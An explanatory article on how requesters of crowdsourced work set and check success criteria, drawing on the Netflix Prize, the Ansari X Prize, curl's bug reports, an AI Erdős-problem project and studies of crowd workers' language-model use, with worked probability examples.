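# How a requester checks that crowdsourced work meets the success criteria

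## What the requester has to decide, and the two ways to get it wrong

Crowdsourcing means offering work to a large group of people through an open call, instead of giving it to an employee or a chosen supplier. The word dates from 2006, but the practice is much older. In 1714 the British government offered the public a reward for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) call the people who set the work "requesters" and the people who do it "workers". A worker today may be one person, a team or an AI system.

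The requester sets the success criteria in advance and must then decide which submissions to accept. Most submissions come from strangers whose skills and motives the requester cannot see. The requester can err by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work.

### How each kind of crowd work settles acceptance

The smallest jobs are paid tasks that take a minute or so, such as tagging a photograph or transcribing a few seconds of speech. Amazon ran the best-known marketplace for them, Mechanical Turk, until it closed the service on 30 September 2026. At its peak the marketplace reportedly had more than 500,000 workers, who typically earned a few cents a task, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* explains that requesters could review each answer before paying. Any answer they hadn't reviewed by the deadline counted as approved.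 The standard limit was 30 days, according to the closure notice, Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

In a contest, the requester sets a prize and workers compete for it. Daniel and colleagues give as examples 99designs, a site for graphic design, and InnoCentive, a site for technical and scientific problems. Some contests pay the best entry, and others pay any entry that meets the stated requirements. A requester who promises a prize for the best of forty logos has to accept one even if all forty are poor.

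Freelance projects work more like ordinary contracting. The requester sets the conditions for acceptance, workers bid, and one of them gets the job before any work is done. The requester then decides whether to accept the work by checking a single delivery against the agreed terms, usually allowing some corrections.

A bounty is a standing offer for a particular result, open to whoever delivers it first. Bounties are common in software security, where the result is a report of a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), and the requester accepts a report by confirming the flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, assess each report and then either give it a severity level or mark it as not a vulnerability, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by the project's long-time lead developer.

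AI agents can now do any of these jobs. The curl project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so many junk reports, many of them written by AI. In March it went back to taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), almost every report showed signs of AI help, and the junk reports had stopped. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the maintainers confirmed roughly 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. The rule for acceptance had not changed, but the maintainers had far more reports to read.

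### The goal, the criterion and the check

A requester's goal is what they want to be true once the work is done. They write down a success criterion, the condition a solution must meet for them to accept it. Then they run a check, a procedure for deciding whether a solution meets the criterion.

The goal and the criterion are easy to confuse, and the research literature does not settle on one of them as the definition of quality. Daniel and colleagues define quality as how far the output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations, which is close to the goal. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) adopts an older definition, conformance to requirements, which is the criterion. The same work can do well by one definition and badly by the other.

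*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI system called Aletheia on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. The goal was to answer the questions Erdős had meant to ask. The criterion was, in effect, a correct answer to each problem as worded, and the check was an AI verifier built into Aletheia. The verifier accepted 212 answers, and mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed, so they passed the check but failed the criterion. Another 50 were correct under a reading of the problem that missed what Erdős intended and often made the problem trivial, so they met the criterion but missed the goal. The remaining 13 correctly answered the questions Erdős had meant to ask.

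None of this required gaming, the deliberate exploitation of a weak check. Some problem statements had lost a condition in transcription. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, and Aletheia did not have the database's conventions. In one case, Erdős himself had made the mistake and the database had copied it accurately.

A stricter check does not help with this kind of failure. A computer can verify a proof line by line if it is written in the programming language Lean, but this only establishes that the proof settles the statement as written. Somebody still has to ask whether it was the right statement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI proof that settled one version of a problem when nobody was sure it was the intended version. Participants in an online forum then worked out which version was intended, and one of them asked the AI system to prove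 that version. They had to see a solution before they could state the criterion properly.

Work can also serve the goal while failing the criterion. In November 2026 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and judged another 36 to be plain bugs, which were worth knowing about if the goal was better software but were not vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw even a low-severity vulnerability, so some of those 36 might have counted a year earlier.

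### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a solution that passes the check but does not do what the requester needs. A false rejection is a sound solution that fails the check. In the Erdős case, 187 of the 200 answers count as false acceptances, because 137 had broken mathematics and another 50 also did not do what the requester needed.

A false acceptance harms the requester and everyone who later relies on the work. One of the 45 reports to curl recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. If the maintainers had accepted it, they and curl's users would have been worse off than with no report.

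A false rejection harms the worker first. CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers*, a guide for researchers who recruited on Mechanical Turk, warns that rejected workers there got no pay for their time and that the rejection lowered their approval rating, which could shut them out of later studies. The guide also shows how easily false rejections happen. Workers received a code to enter as proof that they had finished, and some entered their worker ID by mistake. A requester who checks only the code would reject these workers, though they may have done everything the requester wanted. CloudResearch advises looking at the data before rejecting anyone.

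Rejecting good work hurts the requester too, usually without their noticing. Accepted bad work tends to cause trouble that leads someone back to it, but nothing similar draws attention to a good solution that was rejected. Feng and colleagues used the AI verifier because they had too few experts to evaluate answers to all 700 problems, and their figures don't show how many sound answers it rejected among the other 488.

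The harm from a false rejection depends on the other submissions. If a requester needs one working program and has twenty, wrongly rejecting one is only a nuisance to the requester, though it matters more to the worker who wrote it. If the rejected submission was the only report of a serious security flaw, the flaw goes unfixed.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Checking crowdsourced work is practical because judging a solution often takes much less work than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example, and *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses it too. Solving a hard grid means trying many candidates against interlocking constraints. A patient child can check a filled-in grid by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that nobody has altered the printed clues.

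Plenty of paid work is at least somewhat easier to check than to do. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists code, which people can check by running it, calculations, which they can repeat on a calculator, and web addresses, which they can click. Sometimes the solver can also provide something that makes the answer easier to check. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the proof can yield a certificate that others verify quickly.

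These examples, however, make checking look a little easier than it is. Clicking a link shows that the page exists, but not that it supports the claim. Running a program shows that it works on the inputs somebody tried. If the requester also needs the program to be free of security holes, a handful of trials isn't enough, because the program has to be safe on every input anyone might send. curl has thousands of test cases and thirty years of use, yet its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November.

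Claims that something does *not* exist cause the same difficulty, since it is hard to know when one has searched enough. Feng and colleagues report that the hardest step for the mathematicians in the Erdős project was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature, and that checking the mathematics was easier. Their count of new solutions by the AI system fell from nine to five after the literature search.

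A long report combines several of these problems. If it makes 300 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to trace to its source, checking them all takes 50 hours, and the requester still does not know what the report left out. A building design is even harder to check, because it has to be safe under every load the building will meet, one overlooked load can be enough to bring it down, and nobody can test the building first. A serious reviewer ends up redoing much of the engineer's calculations. Chai and colleagues add that many open-ended tasks, such as translation, have no single right answer and no exact measure of quality, so the requester has nothing definite to compare a submission with.

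### Why a good check can still let in a lot of bad work

Suppose that 200 submissions arrive and 20 of them are good. The requester has a check that passes 95% of good submissions and only 10% of bad ones. That sounds like a decent check. Here is what it does:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 19 | 18 | 37 |
| Fails the check | 1 | 162 | 163 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

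Of the 37 submissions that the requester accepts, 19 are good. That is 51%, or about a coin flip.

The check has not malfunctioned. There were nine bad submissions for every good one, so even a small fraction of the bad ones makes a crowd. In general, if *g* is the share of submissions that are good, *s* the fraction of good ones that pass and *b* the fraction of bad ones that pass, then

share of accepted work that is good = *gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

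The same relation is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that a submission is good are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Passing the check multiplies those odds by *s*/*b*, here 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which makes them 9.5 to 9, barely better than even.

The share of good submissions therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the check. If half of the 200 submissions are good, the same check passes 95 good and 10 bad ones, so 90% of the accepted work is good. If only two are good, on average about 9% of the accepted work is good. With 15% good, roughly the share of reports that curl confirmed in the spring of 2026, the figure would be about 63%.

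This also means that some improvements to the check barely raise the quality of the accepted work. If the requester refines the check until it passes every good submission, the share of accepted work that is good rises from 51% to 53%. Halving the fraction of bad submissions that pass, from 10% to 5%, raises that share from 51% to 68%. Leaving the check alone and attracting twice as many good submissions among the 200 raises it to 70%. A requester who hears that a check is "95% accurate" should ask which submissions the figure refers to and how many bad ones to expect.

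### A library with duplicate records

The later steps use an invented example of a library with a catalogue of 200,000 records. Staff have entered many books twice, with small differences in spelling or date, so the library puts out an open call for a program to find and merge the duplicates. Its goal is for readers to find each book once when they search for it, and for no book to disappear. To meet the library's success criterion, the program must find at least 95% of the true duplicate pairs, and at least 99% of its merges must be correct.

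The library needs to measure both wrong merges and missed duplicates, because a program could avoid every wrong merge by merging nothing, or miss no duplicates by merging everything.

A wrong merge is the program's mistake, and the criterion allows a few. The library can make two mistakes of its own when it judges the program. A false acceptance is taking on a program that falls short of the requirements. For example, a program that finds only 80% of the duplicates might pass because the check happened to use easy records. A false rejection is turning down a program that meets both requirements but does badly by chance on the records in the check. A program could also meet both requirements and still miss the goal, if its few wrong merges all fell on the rare local pamphlets that no other library holds.

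Judging a merge is easier than judging whether the program has found 95% of the duplicates. A librarian can judge a merge by comparing the two original records. To check the 95% requirement, the library has to know about the duplicates the program missed, which are somewhere among the roughly 20 billion possible pairs in 200,000 records.

Those 20 billion pairs cause the same problem for the program that the 180 bad submissions caused for the requester. Suppose 10,000 pairs are true duplicates and the program finds 9,500 of them. If it also mistakes one in a million of the other pairs for duplicates, it makes about 20,000 wrong merges, and only 32% of its merges are correct. For 99% of its merges to be correct, it can make at most 95 wrong merges in the whole catalogue, or about one for every 210 million pairs of different books.

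## Writing success criteria that can be checked

A published success criterion binds both the requester and the workers. Workers use it to decide whether to take part and what to build, sometimes years before the requester judges the result. NASA's *SWE-034*, the acceptance criteria page of its software engineering handbook, tells developers to agree on the criteria with the customer during planning, including the range of acceptable results and who will carry out each check.

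To define success, a requester can set a threshold on a measured quantity, require entrants to demonstrate a feat, give a formal specification, list requirements in a rubric, require work that a reasonable client would accept, or award the prize to the best entry received. Many contests combine these criteria.

### A threshold on a measured quantity: the Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films. Its existing program, Cinematch, predicted ratings of one to five stars from customers' past ratings. To win, a team had to cut Cinematch's error by 10%.

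The contest measured error as the root mean squared error, or RMSE. To calculate it, one takes the difference between each predicted rating and the actual rating, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √( Σ (predicted − actual)² / *n* )

where *n* is the number of ratings. Because of the squaring, a prediction that is two stars off counts four times as much as one that is one star off. According to Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, simply predicting each film's average rating gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525, so the winner had to score 0.8572 or less.

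Netflix gave the teams about 100 million ratings to learn from and withheld another 2.8 million for them to predict. Under its published rules (Netflix, 2006), the company split the withheld ratings at random into two halves and did not say which rating was in which half. It showed each team's score on one half, the "quiz" set, on a public leaderboard, but kept the score on the other half, the "test" set, secret and used it to award the prize.

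In June 2009 a merged team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the target score on the quiz set, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. At the end of that period another merged team, The Ensemble, led the leaderboard by 0.8553 to 0.8554. On the test set BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos was ahead by 0.856704 to 0.856714, but the rules rounded scores to four decimal places, so the teams tied at 0.8567. The rules broke ties in favor of the earlier entry, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted twenty minutes before The Ensemble.

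The teams' scores differed only in the fifth decimal place, and that gap was probably luck, because the teams ranked in opposite orders on two random halves of the same data. Awarding the million dollars to the team that submitted twenty minutes earlier was arbitrary, but hardly more so than awarding it based on that gap, and the teams could have read the tie rule at any time in the previous three years.

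Netflix never put the winning system into service. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's account from inside the company, gives two reasons. The winning entry blended hundreds of models, and when Netflix tested some of its new methods, the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. Netflix had also moved on from predicting ratings. In the DVD business, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film at all, whereas streaming gave Netflix far more data (Gomez-Uribe, 2015). Netflix later dropped star ratings, and its *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* says that many members had been confused about what the stars were for.

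In 2007 Netflix paid a $50,000 progress prize for an entry that combined 107 algorithms and beat Cinematch by 8.43%. Its engineers took the two best algorithms, which together had an RMSE of 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch. They reworked them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to take in new ratings as they arrived, then put both into service. Gomez-Uribe reports that Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings in 2015. The two algorithms had achieved three quarters of the required improvement by the end of the first year, and the rest took two more years and hundreds of models.

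Amatriain calls RMSE, the Netflix Prize's success criterion, a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than whether customers got better recommendations. The rules set no limit on how slow or complicated a system could be, so a team gained by adding another model whenever it slightly reduced the error. Before the contest closed, Lathia (2009) doubted in *Discussing the Netflix Prize* that Netflix could use any leading entry in full. A limit on running time might have produced a more usable winner, though it might also have discouraged some of the experiments.

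Anyone with the data can calculate whether a result meets a threshold, and workers can see how far they have to go, but the right number is hard to choose. People do not rate films consistently, which limits how well any system can predict their ratings, and Feuerverger and colleagues think that a 10% improvement was close to the best possible with these data. If Netflix had asked for 12%, it might never have had a winner. A team that just misses a single threshold also gets nothing. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed file of English text, avoids this by paying 5,000 euros for each one percent of improvement.

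### A demonstrated feat: the Ansari X Prize and the Tag Challenge

Some goals are easier to demonstrate than to measure. The first Kremer Prize, for human-powered flight, went in 1977 to an aircraft that flew a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart, according to a history of such prizes by Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation. An aircraft that could only fly straight could not have won.

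The foundation's own Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately funded spacecraft. XPRIZE's *Deep Tech + Exploration* describes the challenge as building a reliable, reusable craft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres. One flight can't show that a spacecraft is reusable, so the rules required the same vehicle to make the trip twice within two weeks. According to Darling's *Ansari X prize*, the team could also replace no more than 10% of the vehicle's mass between the flights, not counting propellant. A craft that needed months of repairs or a new body after its first flight would therefore have failed.

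The rules also had to define carrying three people. According to HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize*, a craft needed room for three adults of up to 188 centimetres and 90 kilograms each. A later change let a team fly with one pilot and ballast in place of the passengers. The craft SpaceShipOne passed 100 kilometres on 21 June 2004, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Upate* it did not carry the extra weight, so the flight could not have counted. The craft won the prize with flights on 29 September and 4 October.

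The repeat flight requirement tested part of the practical need. The Netflix rules had no such test, but Netflix could have required something similar, such as a month of predictions on its own computers as new ratings came in.

Two flights are still not much evidence of reliability, since a craft that failed on half its flights would succeed twice in a row one time in four. SpaceShipOne never flew again after winning. The rules also limited mass and time but not money, so the flights did not show that the craft was cheap to run.

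A prize can also ask for a feat that is too hard, or ask for it too early. Behar (2012) reports that the foundation wanted goals that teams could reach in three to eight years. America's Space Prize, announced in 2003, offered $50 million for a reusable capsule that could take five astronauts into orbit. It expired in 2010 without a test flight. The $25,000 Orteig Prize for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris drew no competitors in its first five years. Its sponsor renewed the offer in 1924, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927.

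When the requester cannot watch the task being done, the worker has to provide proof. The Tag Challenge of 31 March 2012 offered up to $5,000 to the first team to find and photograph five volunteer "suspects" in Washington, New York, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. That morning the organisers posted a photograph of each suspect wearing a shirt with the event's logo. Each shirt also had a unique code on the front and back that the posted photographs did not show, so a team that faked a sighting by editing the photograph or dressing up a lookalike would not have known the code. A submission counted only if the code was clearly visible, so the organisers could check it by reading a few characters.

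The code proved that somebody had got close enough to photograph the shirt, but not that the team had done so itself. CrowdScanner, the team that won after finding three of the five suspects, ran its own small crowdsourcing project. It offered $500 to anyone who uploaded a picture that the organisers accepted, and $100 to whoever had recruited that person. CrowdScanner didn't need to check the pictures itself because it could rely on the organisers' check.

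### Specifications, rubrics and judgement

A formal specification states the requirement in a language so exact that a computer can decide whether a solution meets it, which avoids later arguments about what the words meant. But it is hard to write, as the Erdős problems showed. Suppose a requester wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the requester must also specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Sorting is one of the simplest programming tasks, and nobody knows how to write a complete specification for something like "a pleasant website".

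A rubric suits work with several qualities that no single measurement captures. A rubric for a translation might give points for accuracy, completeness, terminology and style. Workers can see what counts, and separate scores make a judge's reasons easier to follow than one overall mark would. The shortcomings of rubrics in practice depend largely on the judges, but one comes from adding up the points. In a translated medicine label, for example, points for elegant style can make up for a wrong dose. If a single fault would make the work useless, the requester should make avoiding it a separate condition.

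A requester can also promise to accept whatever a reasonable client in the same position would accept. This covers faults that nobody thought to list, such as a website that has every requested feature but takes a minute to load each page. It also gives the worker some protection against a requester who has changed their mind. But a worker cannot test a solution against this standard in advance, and reasonable people disagree, so it works better as a supplement to definite requirements than as a replacement. Netflix's rules, for example, had judges apply the stated criteria at their "reasonable discretion" and gave them sole discretion only over subjective matters.

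Finally, the requester can promise to pay for the best entry received. This is useful when nobody knows what is possible, because the requester doesn't have to set a target. Netflix planned a second contest this way, with no accuracy target and $500,000 for whichever team was leading after six months. But, as with the forty poor logos, the best entry may be useless. XPRIZE's *Competition Guidelines* (2015), for a contest to build ocean sensors, combined a ranking with minimum standards. A $1 million purse went to the two entries with the highest scores, mainly for accuracy, precision and stability, but they also had to be affordable and easy enough to use. Minimum standards like these let a requester decline to pay when every entry is poor.

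### Drafting the criterion

The requester begins by writing down the goal in a sentence or two, without mentioning numbers or checks. For Netflix, this might have been "help customers find films they will enjoy". This is worth doing even when the goal seems obvious, because once people have a number to aim for, they tend to discuss only the number.

After drafting a criterion, the requester looks for ways to meet its wording without achieving the goal. Suppose the draft for a spaceflight prize reads "carry three people to 100 kilometres, twice". A team could use two different craft, wait two years between flights, rebuild most of the craft in between, choose three very small passengers, or seriously injure them on landing. The Ansari rules closed these loopholes by requiring the same vehicle to make both flights within two weeks, with no more than 10% of its mass replaced. They also set a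 height and weight for passengers and required a safe return. Someone other than the author should look for loopholes too, since authors tend to read their own sentences the way they meant them.

The next step is to separate requirements from preferences. The requester rejects any solution that fails a requirement, however good the rest of it is, and uses preferences only to choose between acceptable solutions. NASA advises ranking the criteria by importance, and a requester who does this often finds that some "requirements" are not necessary. Keeping them makes the requester more likely to reject a sound solution. For example, if a sound solution has a 95% chance of passing each of ten requirements, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

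Then the requester names the evidence that the worker must deliver. Netflix wanted a method it could use, not just a file of predictions, so a team that qualified had one week to hand over its source code and a description detailed enough for another computer scientist to reproduce the results. The judges then checked whether that code and description could reasonably have produced the predictions. If the requester asks for this evidence only after the contest, the winner may have deleted it or may want more money for it.

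Before publishing, the requester tests the draft criterion on a reference solution, which should pass, and on a deliberately bad one, which should fail. Netflix had measurements for part of this test. It knew that Cinematch, a working system, scored 0.9525, and predicting each film's average rating gives a suitably bad solution for comparison. But it had no system that could pass, which is normal when the requester wants something that does not yet exist. The requester can then test the criterion on a made-up result, for example by writing a sample flight report that should pass.

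Before contestants see the draft, a colleague who didn't help write it should apply it to both solutions without the author's help. If the colleague disagrees with the author's verdict on either solution, or has to ask what a word means, the draft needs more work.

Last, the requester fixes the version of the criteria, dates it and says how questions will be answered. It is fair to publish every question with its answer, so that no worker has private guidance. If an answer changes a criterion, the requester issues a new version and says which submissions it applies to. Netflix protected its contestants from one such change by stating that its own later improvements to Cinematch would not alter the target. Some organisers ask for comments before they fix the criteria. *X Prize Foundation Sets Draft Rules for Lunar Lander Challenge* reports that the foundation behind the Ansari prize first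 issued its rules for a contest to build lunar landers as a draft. NASA accepts that criteria may need revising as people come to understand a system better, but it wants the final criteria in the contract for work it buys from outside.

### How much to disclose

Honest workers need to know exactly what counts as success. Otherwise, they waste effort on things the requester does not care about, and the requester rejects work that they could have done correctly with clearer criteria. But if workers also know exactly how the requester will check, some will try to pass the check rather than meet the criteria, much as a student who has seen the exam paper can memorise the answers without learning the subject.

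The usual solution is to publish the full criterion but keep the items used in the check secret. Netflix published its formula, threshold, rounding rule and tie rule, but not the withheld ratings or which half each one belonged to. The Tag Challenge organisers told everyone that a photograph had to show the code, but kept the code itself secret.

Netflix needed two halves because teams can learn about the ratings from their scores. If a team submits a hundred slightly different sets of predictions and keeps the one with the best public score, it will partly be choosing the set that happened to suit those ratings, and that improvement will not carry over to others. Feuerverger and colleagues say that Netflix awarded the prize on the other half to stop teams from tuning their systems in this way. The rules also limited each team to one submission a week at first, though Netflix soon allowed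 one a day. Feedback helps people improve, but the final decision should rest on something they have had no feedback about, even though a hidden test of this kind has its own weaknesses.

If the task is a feat, such as reaching an altitude of 100 kilometres, the requester may not need to hide any part of the test, because a team that knows exactly how the judges will measure the altitude still has to reach it.

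If a requester keeps a check secret, workers cannot point out mistakes in it. Netflix promised to release the withheld ratings after its contest so that anyone could recalculate the scores. But releasing data can also cause harm. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in 2008 that it might be possible to identify some of the customers behind the ratings, despite Netflix's precautions, and Netflix cancelled its planned second contest because of the legal risk.

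### The library writes its criterion

In the invented example, the library first writes "remove the duplicates". A program could follow this instruction by deleting one record from each pair, along with the only note of where the second copy is shelved. The draft does not specify whether the hardback and paperback of a novel are duplicates, or the 1998 and 2004 editions of a textbook. It also does not specify how many duplicates the program has to find or how many mistakes it may make, so a program that stopped after the hundred most obvious pairs would still meet the criterion.

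The library therefore defines two records as duplicates if they describe the same edition of the same book in the same format, even if staff spelled the details differently. It defines merging as replacing duplicates with one record that keeps every shelf location and note. An independent reader then asks how to count a book that staff entered three times, since its records form three duplicate pairs but can be joined in two steps. The library decides to count pairs throughout, so each pair of original records that ends up as one record counts as one merge.

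Next it needs the two numbers. When a duplicate is missed, readers see the book twice until a librarian notices and spends about 6 minutes merging the records by hand. A wrong merge is worse, because one of the two books no longer appears in the catalogue under its own title. Somebody has to notice that it is gone and complain, and a librarian then needs about 30 minutes to find out what happened and rebuild both records.

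One wrong merge is therefore as bad as five missed duplicates, but this ratio does not determine how many of either the library should accept. That also depends on how much time it has to fix them. The library decides that it can spare 100 hours, and divides them equally between the two kinds of mistake. As before, it estimates that the catalogue has 10,000 duplicate pairs.

| | Missed duplicates | Wrong merges |
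|---|---|---|
| Time to put one right | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time available | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Number the library can afford | 500 | 100 |
| What this means for the program | finds 9,500 of 10,000 pairs | 9,500 of 9,600 merges are correct |
| Requirement | at least 95% found | at least 99% correct (98.96%, rounded up) |

The 100 hours are a tenth of the 1,000 hours it would take to merge all 10,000 pairs by hand, not counting the time to find them.

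With two separate requirements, a program cannot make up for losing books by finding more duplicates. Under a single limit of 100 hours for both kinds of mistake together, a program that found every duplicate but made 200 wrong merges would have passed, and 200 books would have been missing from the catalogue until readers complained. The library's estimate of 30 minutes also leaves out readers who would have given up without complaining.

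The 30-minute figure also depends on the worker's program keeping a log of every merge and a copy of the original records. Without these, a librarian might need two and a half hours to reconstruct the lost record. The library could then accept only 20 wrong merges and would have to raise the second requirement to 99.8%. It therefore makes the log part of the required evidence. It also asks for a separate list of merges that involve rare local pamphlets, so that staff can review each one before it takes effect. Speed is only a preference, since the program can run overnight.

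The library quickly tests the draft criteria with a deliberately bad program that merges all records with the same title. The program fails them because the catalogue has dozens of different books called *Collected Poems* and *Introduction to Economics*. The library then publishes the definitions, both percentages and a few worked examples, but does not reveal which records it will use to test the programs.

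## Checking many small answers: repetition, known answers and sampling

A requester who pays a crowd to say which of 10,000 photographs show a dog cannot check every answer without doing the whole job themselves. Requesters therefore pay several workers to answer each question, mix in questions whose answers they already know, or carefully check a random sample and judge the rest by it. They can work out how much checking is enough with short probability calculations. These calculations depend on assumptions about the workers, and language models such as ChatGPT have made one of those assumptions much less reliable.

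### Majority voting

In majority voting, several workers answer the same question separately, and the requester takes the answer that most of them gave. Suppose each worker is right about the photographs 85% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three workers are right or if exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

A majority of three workers therefore gives the right answer 93.9% of the time, and a majority of five does so 97.3% of the time. Over 1,000 photographs, one worker makes about 150 mistakes, a majority of three makes 61 and a majority of five makes 27.

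A third answer can change the majority only when the first two workers disagree, which happens on 25.5% of the photographs (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). If the requester buys a third answer only for those photographs, the majorities are the same as with three answers every time, but the average falls to 2.26 answers per photograph.

Majority voting increases the error rate on questions that most workers get wrong. If 60% of workers mistake a picture of a wolf for a dog, a majority vote of three workers will be wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of more workers is even more likely to be wrong.

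The calculation also multiplies the workers' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Their errors aren't independent if they copy from each other, so Daniel and colleagues count a lack of collusion as one mark of a good group of workers. Workers who have never met can also make related errors if they paste the question into the same language model.

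Suppose all three workers do this on half the photographs, and the model is also right 85% of the time. On those photographs the three identical answers give no more information than one, so the majority is right 85% of the time. On the other half it is still right 93.9% of the time, which makes the overall average about 89.5%. Hiring more workers who behave in the same way cannot raise this above 92.5%, because half of the answers would still come from the model alone.

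The requester is unlikely to notice, because the workers now agree more often, and a requester who treats agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the work had improved. When three workers answer independently, they are unanimous on about 62% of the photographs, and about 0.5% of those answers are wrong. With the pasting, they are unanimous on 81%, and 9.5% of those answers are wrong.

### How often crowd workers use language models

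The best-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). The researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and summaries produced by ChatGPT. The classifier labelled between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Reports such as The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* still quoted the higher figure when Amazon announced that it was closing the marketplace. But 46 summaries is a very small sample, and summarising is a task language models do easily.

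A month later, most of the same team repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, and again estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% when the researchers took no precautions, and 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image so that workers could not copy the text. The summaries that the classifier labelled AI-written were also much more alike than the others, as one would expect if they shared a source.

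Measurements of AI use from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers a model had written. Their Mechanical Turk data still cast doubt on voting, because about 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses and may have been working together.

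The largest measurement of AI use, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. It therefore did not rely on guessing from text or keystrokes. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but they used it in only 1% of all submissions, and the rate did not rise detectably over the three years. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 people.

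The 1% could be too low, since three quarters of these workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those histories. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because they studied only people who used ChatGPT every week. The gap between 1% and a third comes mostly from the difference in tasks. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, while the 2023 experiments used a task that seems well suited to a language model. A requester with a task like that should not expect the 1% rate to apply.

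The difference matters a lot for voting. If each of three workers independently pastes the same model's answer 1% of the time, at least two of them do so on about 3 questions in 10,000, which is too few to worry about. If each does it 30% of the time, at least two do so on 22% of the questions. At the rate that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, that share would be 93%, and the requester would mostly be paying several workers for the same model's answer.

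All of these studies are about people who ask a model for help, but an AI agent can also fill in a whole survey by itself. The evidence on how often this happens conflicts. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, for the claim that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Gordon works for Prolific, which has an interest in the answer. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI.

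Some of those who failed were surely people, because 2.4% of participants failed the same tests in person. That rate can't explain a failure rate of 41%, although inattentive people online may fail more often than people in a laboratory.

### What platforms and requesters do about it

Prolific checks identity documents against a live video when people join, and later asks some of them for a new video without warning, according to Denison's *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (2025). It also offers requesters two automatic checks on the work itself, described in Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* One looks for signs that a participant used a language model, such as copying and pasting or switching browser tabs, but only on questions with free-text answers. The other looks for signs of an automated agent on every type of question. Prolific launched the agent check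 in February 2026 and promises to refund twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent, according to an open letter by its chief executive, Bradley.

Denison claims that the free-text check has a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of the answers it flags are AI-written. Precision doesn't measure how many AI-written answers the check misses.

The check also does not cover the short answers that requesters usually put to a vote. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of the assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Requesters rarely caught the help and approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost the same share as for the rest. Instructions had clearly prohibited AI for 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, and requesters paid for all of them.

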